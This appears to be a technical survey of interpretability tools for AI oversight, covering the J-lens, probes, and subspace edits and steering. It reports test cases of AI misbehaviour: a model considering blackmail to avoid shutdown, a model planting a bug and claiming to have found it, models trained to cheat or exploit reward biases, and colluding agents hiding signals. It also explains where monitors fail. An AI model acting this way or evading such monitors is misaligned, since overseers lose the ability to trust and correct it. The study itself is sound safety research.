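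In another experiment, the model continued text broken into lines of similar length, which requires tracking how many characters fit on a line. It broke the line in about the right place, although no number appeared in the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. They replaced the J-lens amounts for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The model's answer changed to 65, but its line break stayed where it was.

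| Task | Relevant word in the J-lens readout | Swap changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Almost always |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | Yes | Almost always |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Rarely |
| Detect a sentence in another language | Yes | Rarely |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Usually |
| Give the first letter of that length | Yes, at more positions | Usually |
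| Continue the text with line breaks | Almost never | No |

These results come from eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The language result is weaker evidence of a bypass because the researchers changed only the question tokens, so the model could have continued in Spanish by attending to the Spanish text. In the line-length experiment, they applied the swap at every position. The more important finding there is that the model used a count that did not appear in the readout. It may have held the count along directions that do not match the words for numbers.

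The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. They trained probes for properties such as verb tense and programming language, then removed the part of each probe that lay in the J-space. Real past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Asking the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past raised "past" in the J-lens readout but left the probe near its baseline. A monitor that used only the J-lens could therefore miss a property that the model had represented, or report an imagined property as real.

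Much of what lies outside the J-space probably matters little for safety. A sparse autoencoder learned features from Sonnet 4.5's activations, and at most about 15% of them aligned with the J-space, excluding those that simply predict the next token. The features with the weakest alignment mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

An overseer may also be able to bring information into the J-space by asking about it, as happened with the line length. But asking changes the model's task, so the new readout would not show what influenced the original behaviour.

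### Effects that travel by another route

A map of connections can be accurate and still miss an effect that travels by a route it doesn't cover. For example, some neurons in a model's last MLP write along directions that the unembedding barely reads, yet they change the model's confidence in its prediction.

#### Neurons that act through normalisation

Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but appear to have almost no effect on the token scores. Training with weight decay penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding reads about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions very weakly, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This makes the vector longer, so the final normalisation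 shrinks the part that the unembedding does read.

Suppose the final vector has two dimensions and the model divides it by its length. The unembedding then gives token A a score of five times the first number and token B a score of zero. The vector (3, 0) has length 3 and becomes (1, 0), so A scores 5 and has a probability of 99.3%. If a neuron adds 4 in the second dimension, the vector becomes (3, 4), which has length 5. After division it is (0.6, 0.8), so A scores 3 and its probability falls to 95.3%. A still ranks first, but the neuron has lowered its probability by changing a dimension that the unembedding doesn't use.

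To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activity at its average and measured how much the loss changed, once with the normalisation responding as usual and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made little difference for 100 random neurons but greatly reduced the effect for six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B, where removing them changed the model's confidence but seldom its top prediction.

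Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, later removed the normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the changing scale with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. Performance fell only slightly on most text. In GPT-2 medium, the three main entropy neurons lost their effect completely, as Stolfo and colleagues' explanation predicts. Fine-tuning with the normalisation left in place weakened their effect but did not eliminate it, so the removal may not account for the whole change.

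The problem also affects estimates for attention heads. Researchers often treat the final normalisation scale as constant when they estimate a head's direct contribution to the output. Baroni and colleagues found that the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average true effect in the original GPT-2 small, and zero in the version without normalisation. But removing normalisation did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching an activation, so the errors in that method must come from other nonlinear steps.

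Entropy neurons probably pose little danger themselves. They scale all the token scores together, so they can make unlikely tokens more or less frequent but cannot promote a particular one. They matter for oversight because a map based only on the unembedding's weights would show them having almost no effect.

#### Content that the output directions do not show

The unembedding is also a poor guide to the middle layers. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models about the size of GPT-2 small, converted each component's output into token scores and compared these with the model's final scores. At every layer, the token scores from attention were 75° to 96° from the final scores, so they did little to favour the eventual prediction.

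The model still depended on this content. Oskin rotated the heads' value vectors by 10° towards the final prediction, which raised the loss 64 times as much as random rotations of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated value instead of averaging values from other positions, the two kinds of rotation did almost equal damage. Oskin concludes that the model keeps this content away from the output directions so that averaging across tokens does not blur its predictions.

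Content at an angle of 90° to the final scores could still affect the unembedding's output by raising the scores of tokens that the model does not end up outputting. The result is good evidence that the logit lens will miss some content in the middle layers, because it applies the unembedding directly, but not that the J-lens would miss it too, because the J-lens accounts for the effects of later layers.

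Two of Oskin's other findings are more relevant to monitoring. Pushing every layer towards the output directions reduced the number of effective dimensions in the middle of the network from about 25 to 14, but scores on standard language tests stayed in the normal range. A developer could therefore change where a model holds its intermediate content without those tests showing it. Models trained from different random seeds also held their concepts along nearly perpendicular directions, so an overseer would need to map a model again after retraining.

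Oskin could also choose axes at random before training and get the model to use them, with no loss of quality. This might make a model's internals easier to map. But it fixes only the axes along which activations vary independently, so an overseer would still have to find where each concept lies.

#### Effects on later tokens

Information can also affect later words without affecting the next one. When Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the user's message, Sonnet 4.5 did not mention lightning in its answer until it had to name the thought it detected.

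The J-lens can pick up such delayed effects because it also averages over later positions, and it sometimes gives an early warning. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "dangerous" were among the top J-lens tokens while the model was still reading the message. Before post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant, the same model showed no such reaction at that point.

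### Channels that open only in rare contexts

Averaging over contexts can hide a channel that is strong but seldom open. Suppose that moving along a direction by one unit raises the score of a harmful action by 10 in one context out of 10,000 and has no effect in the others. Its average effect is

(1 × 10 + 9,999 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.001.

A direction with an effect of 0.1 in every context would have an average effect 100 times as large, even though its effect in the rare context is 100 times smaller.

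The standard J-lens averages over only 1,000 passages. If a channel opens in only one passage in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that the sample misses it, and its measured effect is then exactly zero. A 95% chance of including at least one such passage would require about 30,000 passages, and the channel's average effect would still be tiny. The passages are also only 128 tokens long and resemble ordinary training text, so they may never open a channel that depends on a long task with tools.

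Some ways of reducing noise would make rare channels even harder to detect. Gurnee and colleagues tried taking the median over passages instead of the mean, and considered leaving out passages with unusually large Jacobians. The median of 9,999 zeros and one 10 is zero, so taking the median can erase a rare channel, and an outlier rule may exclude the very passage that opens one. They found little difference between the mean and median versions on tasks such as arithmetic, translation and rhyming, but such tests cannot show what happens to rare channels.

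Maps based on weights do not depend on how often a context occurs, so they could include the connection. But they would not show when the connection is active, and it would be one of many strong matches.

A model that deceives users only after a rare trigger phrase may still represent deception along the same direction as in other contexts. An overseer who reads that direction during deployment could then detect the deception when it happens. Rare triggers are a serious problem when the model also uses a direction missing from the overseer's map.

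### Audits using the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for hidden reasoning in tests of misbehaviour. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and that the executive plans to shut it down that day. While the model read about the affair, before it had written anything, its top J-lens tokens included "leverage" and "black", the start of "blackmail". As it read about the shutdown, they included "threat" and "survival".

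"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, suggesting the model had recognised the scenario as a test. The researchers ablated the J-lens vectors for 28 such tokens and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| Result | Unmodified model | Test-related vectors ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Model stated that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The blackmail attempts are the more informative result. J-lens vectors promote particular words, so removing those for "fake" and "scenario" could stop the model from writing that it is in a test without removing its recognition of the test. The change in behaviour suggests that the removed directions also influenced the model's decisions. But the comparison was with the unmodified model, not with one that had 28 unrelated vectors removed, so general disruption could explain part of the change. In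 most of the ablated runs the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

Similar signs appeared in audits of Opus 4.6, a later Claude model. In one audit, after failing to find a bug in some code, the model decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" and "fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written any word related to deception. These are selected cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often the J-lens would miss a deceptive plan.

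#### Models with implanted aims

Stronger tests use models whose developers deliberately gave them bad aims. One team trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Later safety training only partly removed the misbehaviour.

The researchers gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers. As it began to answer, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were often among its top J-lens tokens, but they hardly ever appeared in a comparison model without this training. None of the versions showed a signal on requests that did not involve coding, so an overseer who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

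The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readout even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the comparison model's readout. The logit lens showed neither word in the model with the hidden aim.

Both results show that training can leave a trace in the J-space that is not visible in a model's answers. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. The signal in the cheating model was also present when it had only read the documents and had not yet practised cheating. At that stage, at least, the readout may have reflected the topics in its training text more than an intention to deceive.

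#### An automated auditor

In another test, an AI agent used the J-lens to check 18 claims about what a model had represented in six transcripts. The right answers came from natural-language autoencoders, in which one model learns to describe an activation in words and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoders on four transcripts, but did worse with the J-lens on the other two.

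One of these transcripts began with a message in English about drinking late at night, and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those early positions. The information may have been outside the J-space, but the autoencoder could also have been wrong, or the information might have appeared in the J-lens at other layers, since the agent could read only one.

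### Agents that collude

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) applied the J-lens to groups of four agents, all running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In some groups, two agents had private instructions to work together against the task. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had at least one word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their top J-lens tokens, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions. The difference was clearest for words of remorse, which appeared for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents.

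The other 14 colluders might have represented the collusion outside the J-space, or in words that the researchers didn't count. The figure of 86 is also hard to interpret because the colluders had been instructed to collude, so the readout may partly have reflected those instructions rather than a plan.

A card-counting experiment gives better evidence that colluding agents use the J-space. One agent hid a signal about the count in casual remarks, and its partner had to decode it as negative, neutral or hot. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the J-lens amounts for "Negative" and "HOT" at every position except the one where the partner gave its answer. An exact swap made the partner read 30% of negative hands as hot, and a slightly stronger swap raised this to 57%. Without a swap, or with random pairs of words, the figure was at most 2%, so much of the decoding seems to have passed through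 these two directions. Some of the information may have taken another route, since the exact swap didn't make the partner read most negative hands as hot, but imprecise J-lens vectors could also explain this.

They also built a detector, J-PACT, that looks for J-space concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest of the group. The table compares it with probes trained on labelled examples of collusion. Each figure is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen group with colluders as more suspicious than a randomly chosen group without them, averaged over four models. Guessing would give 0.5.

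| Scenarios | Trained activation probes | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Different types of task, with different roles for each agent | 0.729 | 0.519 |
| Hidden signals in card counting | 0.999 | 0.991 |

The probes read whole activations, so their advantage could mean that some information about collusion lies outside the J-space. But the probes were also trained on labels, which J-PACT does not use. J-PACT also assumes that honest agents have similar roles, and it did worst in scenarios where they did not. In those scenarios, a simple score for collusion-related words in the J-space reached 0.652, so the J-space held more information about collusion than J-PACT extracted. A fairer test would train one probe on the J-space part of the activations and another on the remainder.

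### Misbehaviour that becomes routine

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect misaligned behaviour. They warn that a model could practise a harmful behaviour until it becomes automatic and no longer passes through the J-space, as seems to happen with line breaks. A plan might also depend on a concept that no single token names.

Evidence on this from the cheating model is limited. Its signal grew stronger after it practised cheating on coding tasks, the opposite of what one would expect if the behaviour were becoming automatic. But this practice may have been small compared with the amount of text from which a model learns where to break lines. The signal then weakened after safety training, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. It may have weakened because the model was less inclined to cheat, or because the remaining cheating had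 become harder to detect with the J-lens.

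## Reading a safety signal from the directions that later layers use

The J-lens audits looked for suspicious words without using labelled examples. An overseer who has labelled examples can train a probe on the whole activation. These probes detected collusion better than a method confined to the J-space. But they may rely on directions that no later component reads, and those directions could stop carrying the signal when the inputs or the model change. Restricting a probe to directions that later components read might make it more dependable, but it would lose some information.

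### How a probe chooses its directions

A linear probe calculates a score from an activation h,

score = w · h + b,

where w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make −ln p small for examples that have the property and −ln(1 − p) small for those that don't.

This procedure takes no account of later layers. It gives weight to any direction that helps separate the labelled examples. That direction may carry the property itself, something that happened to accompany it in the training data, or what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing.

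A control task is one of several ways to check what a probe's accuracy means. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A large difference is evidence that the information is present and that the probe is not just fitting arbitrary patterns. Showing that the model uses the information requires an experiment that changes the activation.

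One such experiment is amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the probe's direction w and measure how much the model's performance drops. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so they can repeat the fitting and removal several times.

If a model has a redundant copy of some information, removing one copy can leave its behavior unchanged even though it uses that information, as in the earlier case of two flags that each trigger a refusal. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction is therefore not a test of necessity. Removing one direction produced the full drop in performance when small models tracked whether a count was odd or even, but when the task was matching brackets, more directions had to be removed in some early layers of a Mamba model.

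### When the probe and the model rely on different features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what the model uses. Their probe detected whether a statement was true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe each activation as a sum of features, where feature i has strength f_i and direction d_i. The probe's score is then approximately

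sum over i of f_i × (w · d_i).

They ranked the features by the size of w · d_i, and again by how strongly each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Ablating features that ranked highly in both changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%.

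Part of the contrast comes from how Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features, which they chose for their effect on the answer. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% against 9%. The probe-only features also had more effect than random ones, so the model does use them, though weakly.

The ranking by w · d_i also leaves out how active each feature is. Removing 16 features selected partly by activity changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe. Variance mattered in the same way in the regressions for V1 and V2.

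In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a sharper separation. They traced which features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score and which to the next token, then removed the features that belonged to only one of the two groups.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
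| Those behind the probe score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |

A model can recognise a toxic quotation in a harassment report and continue with a harmless word, so it makes sense that the two groups differ. But the experiment measured only the next token, so it could have missed effects on later words. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, and in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features behind the truthfulness score did not change the score.

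### Splitting a probe's weights

If a later component reads h through a known linear map, one can split the probe exactly. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the component's read directions. Then

w_read = U Uᵀ w and w_unread = w − w_read,

and the score is w_read · h + w_unread · h + b.

The receiver in the earlier three-unit example computed x1 + x2. A probe with weights (1, 0, 2) splits into a read part, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and an unread part, (0.5, −0.5, 2). For the activation (3, 2, 5), the probe's score is 13. The read part contributes 2.5 and the unread part 10.5, so most of the score comes from activity that the receiver does not use.

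The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, but their Jacobian J describes how their output responds to small changes in h. Averaging J over many inputs can hide directions whose effect changes sign, as the J-lens example showed. Averaging JᵀJ instead avoids this, because squared effects don't cancel. In that example, the second direction's average effect was 0, but its average squared effect is 1, compared with 0.25 for the first direction. The read directions are then those with the largest average squared effects.

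However, there is no natural cut-off between "large" and "small". *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the Jacobian from a layer to the token scores. It reports an effective rank of 57 for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model, and treats 94% and 86% of the dimensions, respectively, as unread. These figures could still be consistent with the evidence that later layers need nearly the whole residual stream, because an effective rank discounts weak directions and a Jacobian describes only small changes around the inputs tested. A direction that counts as unread on those inputs may matter on others.

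Cutting the weights is also a poor way to build a restricted probe, because weights fitted to the whole activation may not suit the part that remains. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) points to a related problem. It proves that, under standard conditions, if two models always give the same output scores, their final-layer activations can differ only by an invertible linear map. Such a map can make perpendicular directions no longer perpendicular, which changes what U Uᵀ w retains. Training a new probe on Uᵀh avoids both problems.

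### An illustration with one read and one unread direction

The following numbers are an invented illustration, not experimental results. A flag s is +1 when a request is dangerous and −1 when it is not, and the two cases are equally common. The activation has one read and one unread direction,

x_read = s + noise and x_unread = 2s + noise,

where both noise terms are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.

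The best full probe calculates x_read + 2 × x_unread, which equals 5s plus noise with a standard deviation of √5. It judges the sign of s correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a probe that uses only x_read.

The table shows what happens if the directions change later but the probes stay the same. In the last row, the read direction never carried the flag, so the full probe learned to use only the unread direction.

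| Situation | Full probe | Restricted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Unread direction becomes pure noise | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Unread direction carries −2s | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| Read direction becomes pure noise | 96.3% | 50% |
| Flag was never in the read direction | 97.7% | 50% |

The restricted probe does better only when the unread direction fails. If that direction became pure noise on some inputs and stayed the same on the rest, the restricted probe would have higher average accuracy only if the noise affected more than about 46% of inputs. If the link reversed instead, the threshold would be about 16%. The case for restriction therefore depends on whether unread directions fail more often than read ones.

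### Direct comparisons of restricted and full probes

Two studies have directly compared restricted and full probes, both for predicting whether a model's answer is correct. They found their subspaces with distributed alignment search, which uses interventions rather than a Jacobian. It learns a subspace such that replacing the model's activations there with those from another input makes the model answer as if it had received that other input. No published study appears to have made this comparison for a safety property such as deception.

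*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, then changed details that should not affect the answer, for example by adding typos or translating the prompt. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| What the probe read | Original inputs | Changed inputs |
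|---|---|---|
| Features with a causal role in the task | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Whole activation at the last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Background features | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The causal features did best on both kinds of input, and their lead over the whole activation grew when the inputs changed. But this lead came from three of the five tasks, and the two probes performed almost identically on the other two. The causal features can also lie at an earlier token, so part of their advantage may come from reading a better position rather than from ignoring directions that later layers don't use.

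Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and then judge them with a "Yes" or "No". They used probes to try to predict whether each verdict was right and whether each program was correct. They trained a probe restricted to six dimensions and an unrestricted one on a single programming language, then tested both on that language and two others.

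| Model and prediction | Full probe, same language | Full probe, other languages | Six dimensions, same language | Six dimensions, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, verdict | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b, verdict | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, program | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-20b, program | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

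The restricted probe had a clear advantage only for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. Random six-dimensional subspaces scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in the other languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned ones, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the advantage. But the two probes were also trained differently. The full probe learned to predict which verdicts were right, while the restricted one learned to tell "Yes" verdicts from "No" verdicts, and Campos and colleagues used its confidence as the score. When both probes were trained to predict whether a program was correct, the restricted one scored 0.020 higher for one model and 0.027 lower for the other.

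Both probes did worse when the type of programming problem changed. When Campos and colleagues trained them on Qwen3-Coder's answers to algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that call software libraries, neither predicted the verdicts better than chance.

Their results also show that a direction can control an answer without indicating whether the answer is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, patching the six dimensions produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on those dimensions predicted correctness no better than a probe on random dimensions. Huang and colleagues found similar cases in earlier layers, probably because the model computes these features whether or not it answers correctly. An overseer should therefore test whether a read direction predicts the property of interest before building a monitor on it.

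### Why probes fail in practice

Some probe failures are unrelated to which directions the probe reads. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones.

The long prompts hid a short request among software code and could run to about a million tokens. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected gives more weight to relevant tokens, averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones, although they had trained it only on short prompts. It also passes each activation through a small neural network, but a probe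 with such a network and no windows missed 87.9% of the long attacks. The main problem was therefore how the probe combined tokens, and restricting it to the directions that later layers read would not have solved that.

The work led to probes that now monitor Gemini in use. Someone who optimises inputs against a probe can still defeat it, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

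In other cases, the training data didn't match the inputs the probe was used on. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on invented conversations to recognise when a model's response could have serious consequences. They tested them on six other data sets, most of them from real sources, including medical dialogues. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55%, but probes can need about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar accuracy. Adding just 32 examples from the target data improved the probe, so the activations contained useful information that it had not been using.

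*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. The probes became much less accurate on tasks they weren't trained on, especially those with long answers. But probes trained and tested on the same task worked well, so the information was still present.

#### Monitors that outlive their model

Updating a model can also make a probe unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, applied up to twelve kinds of update to each model while keeping the probes fixed, and counted how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

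Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a large drop in monitor performance in 1% to 3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Monitors for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 8% for monitors that predict refusals.

The information usually survived the update. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

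Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to different directions. Duan did not identify those directions, so we cannot tell from the results whether probes restricted to the directions that later layers use would have kept working longer.

### Unread directions and unfamiliar inputs

Even if restricted probes turned out to be more robust, the rest of the activation would still be useful because it can show that an input is unlike the training data and that a probe's output may be unreliable.

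Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The last layer of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, turns 2,048 numbers into scores for 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 dimensions have no effect on the scores. Zöngür and colleagues used singular value decomposition of this layer's weights to divide the activation into a "decisive" part, which affects the scores strongly, and an "insignificant" part, which has little or no effect. They placed the boundary where the two parts had about the same average length on training images.

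They judged how familiar an image was by averaging the cosine similarity between the insignificant part of its activation and the closest matches from the training images. This worked better than using the whole activation for detecting images very different from the training data. They suggest that training pushes activations towards the directions of known classes, so even a strange image can look like a known class in the decisive part. Training affects the insignificant part much less, so that part keeps more general information about the input.

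For images closer to the training data, the decisive part was more useful, and the best detector combined both parts. These results come from the final layer of image classifiers, where no later component can use the insignificant directions. In the middle of a language model, a later layer might use them, so the distinction between decisive and insignificant directions would be less clear.

In the invented example with the flag, x_unread usually lies near 2 or −2 during training and falls between −1 and 1 only about 16% of the time. Once the direction becomes pure noise, x_unread falls in that range 68% of the time. An overseer could notice this change over a batch of inputs without any new labels, then switch to the restricted probe or retrain the full one. An overseer who had discarded the unread direction would miss the change.

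### Is a used signal harder to lose?

The main argument for restricted probes is that training tends to preserve the signals a model uses. If fine-tuning removed a signal the model needs, the outputs would get worse, and training would tend to restore the signal. Training does nothing to restore an unread signal, because losing it leaves the outputs unchanged. Huang and colleagues make a related argument, that only features a model uses can reliably indicate how it will behave.

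But training preserves what the model's performance depends on, which may not include any particular direction. Suppose training reorders the three-unit sender's units from (3, 2, 5) to (5, 3, 2), and the receiver now adds the second and third units, so its output is still 5. An old probe that adds the first two units now gives 8, even though it read exactly what the receiver used before the change. Lee and Kondor's result implies that any invertible change of this kind at the final layer can leave a model's outputs unchanged if the unembedding changes to match. Duan's retrained probes suggest that fine-tuning often has a similar effect in practice, although Duan did not test whether the models used the signals.

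Training might even move the directions that later layers read more than the ones they don't. Zöngür and colleagues say that no gradient pushes activations along insignificant directions. Fine-tuning changes how a model uses information, so the directions the model uses may be the most likely to move. Duan's results are mixed. Some of the updates retrained how models handle personal information, and the monitors for personal information were the most fragile. But fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal monitors comparatively stable.

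The argument is stronger when only the inputs change, because later layers then keep reading the same directions. Even then, the protection depends on what the model uses the signal for. If a harmful behaviour needs the signal, suppressing the signal also prevents the behaviour. In the card-counting experiment, the partner had to decode the hidden signal to cheat. But if the signal makes a model refuse dangerous requests, an input that suppresses it could both make the model comply and keep the restricted probe from detecting the request. A probe that also covered unread directions might still detect a copy of the signal there.

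## Changing behaviour through a chosen subspace

An intervention has to change what later layers do with a signal, while a probe only has to find it. An overseer usually wants everything else to stay the same, and one way to attempt this is to confine the change to a subspace.

With V Vᵀ as the projection onto the subspace, as in Wang's deletion of two directions, the basic interventions on an activation x are

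deletion: x − α V Vᵀ x

steering: x + λ r, where r lies in the subspace

patching: x + V Vᵀ (x′ − x), where x′ comes from another run.

α and λ set the strength of deletion and steering. None of these formulas depends on the later layers, so they cannot guarantee that the model uses the subspace or that its other behaviour stays the same.

### Edits confined to unused directions

Some methods constrain the change to protect other behaviour. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this when correcting facts stored in a model's weights. It treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory. The MLP's neuron activity for a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" is a key, k, which W turns into a value, v = Wk, that leads the model to predict "Paris". An edit adds a matrix to W so that some keys produce new values.

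To protect other facts, Fang and colleagues collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. They then find the directions that these keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues of 0.01 or less. If these eigenvectors are the columns of U, then P = U Uᵀ projects onto the unused directions. Multiplying the edit Δ by P gives

(W + ΔP) K₀ ≈ W K₀,

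so the protected keys produce nearly the same values as before. Within this limit, the method chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔP K_p‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and new values for the current edits and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The middle term keeps the change small, and the last one protects the earlier edits.

AlphaEdit changes how W acts along directions in which the protected inputs have no component. These directions form a different kind of null space from a reader's.

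For example, suppose W is the single row (2, 0), the protected key is (1, 0) and the new key is (1, 1). Both keys give 2, and the new one should give 5. The smallest sufficient change to W is adding (1.5, 1.5), but this raises the protected output to 3.5. The constrained edit adds (0, 3), which gives 5 for the new key and leaves the protected output at 2. But if the sample omitted a fact with the key (0, 1), that fact's output would change from 0 to 3, twice as much as under the unconstrained edit.

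After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT, a similar method without the projection. The score on closely related facts, which the edits should have left unchanged, fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in their *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained similar results and then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the available directions. But GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation, and they could not rule out an error in the evaluation.

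Llama 3 8B's score on a test of when to refuse held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The edited models also produced incoherent text after 2,000 edits, even though their probability-based scores matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused the incoherence. In Gemma 2 2B, only 45% of the edits worked, possibly because that model normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the stream.

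#### Steering only harmful prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, apply the same idea to activations. The usual way to make a model refuse more often is to add a fixed vector r, the difference between its average activations on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers. This affects harmless prompts too. AlphaSteer replaces the activation h with

h + λ Δ P h,

where P projects onto directions that activations from harmless prompts hardly use. Sheng and colleagues fit Δ so that ΔPh is close to r for harmful prompts. For harmless ones it is close to zero, so the method needs no separate classifier to decide when to steer.

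They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of jailbreaks the model resisted, followed by its average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness.

| Model | Unmodified | Fixed refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 / 67.1 | 100.0 / 29.1 | 91.9 / 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 / 77.6 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 97.3 / 75.9 |
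| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 / 63.8 | 99.4 / 2.4 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept almost all of the models' usefulness but gave up a little safety. Its weakest result was on requests written in cipher, where Llama resisted 63% of attacks, compared with 100% with the fixed vector. This might be because a harmful prompt receives little steering when its activation resembles those of harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues did not test large models or reasoning models.

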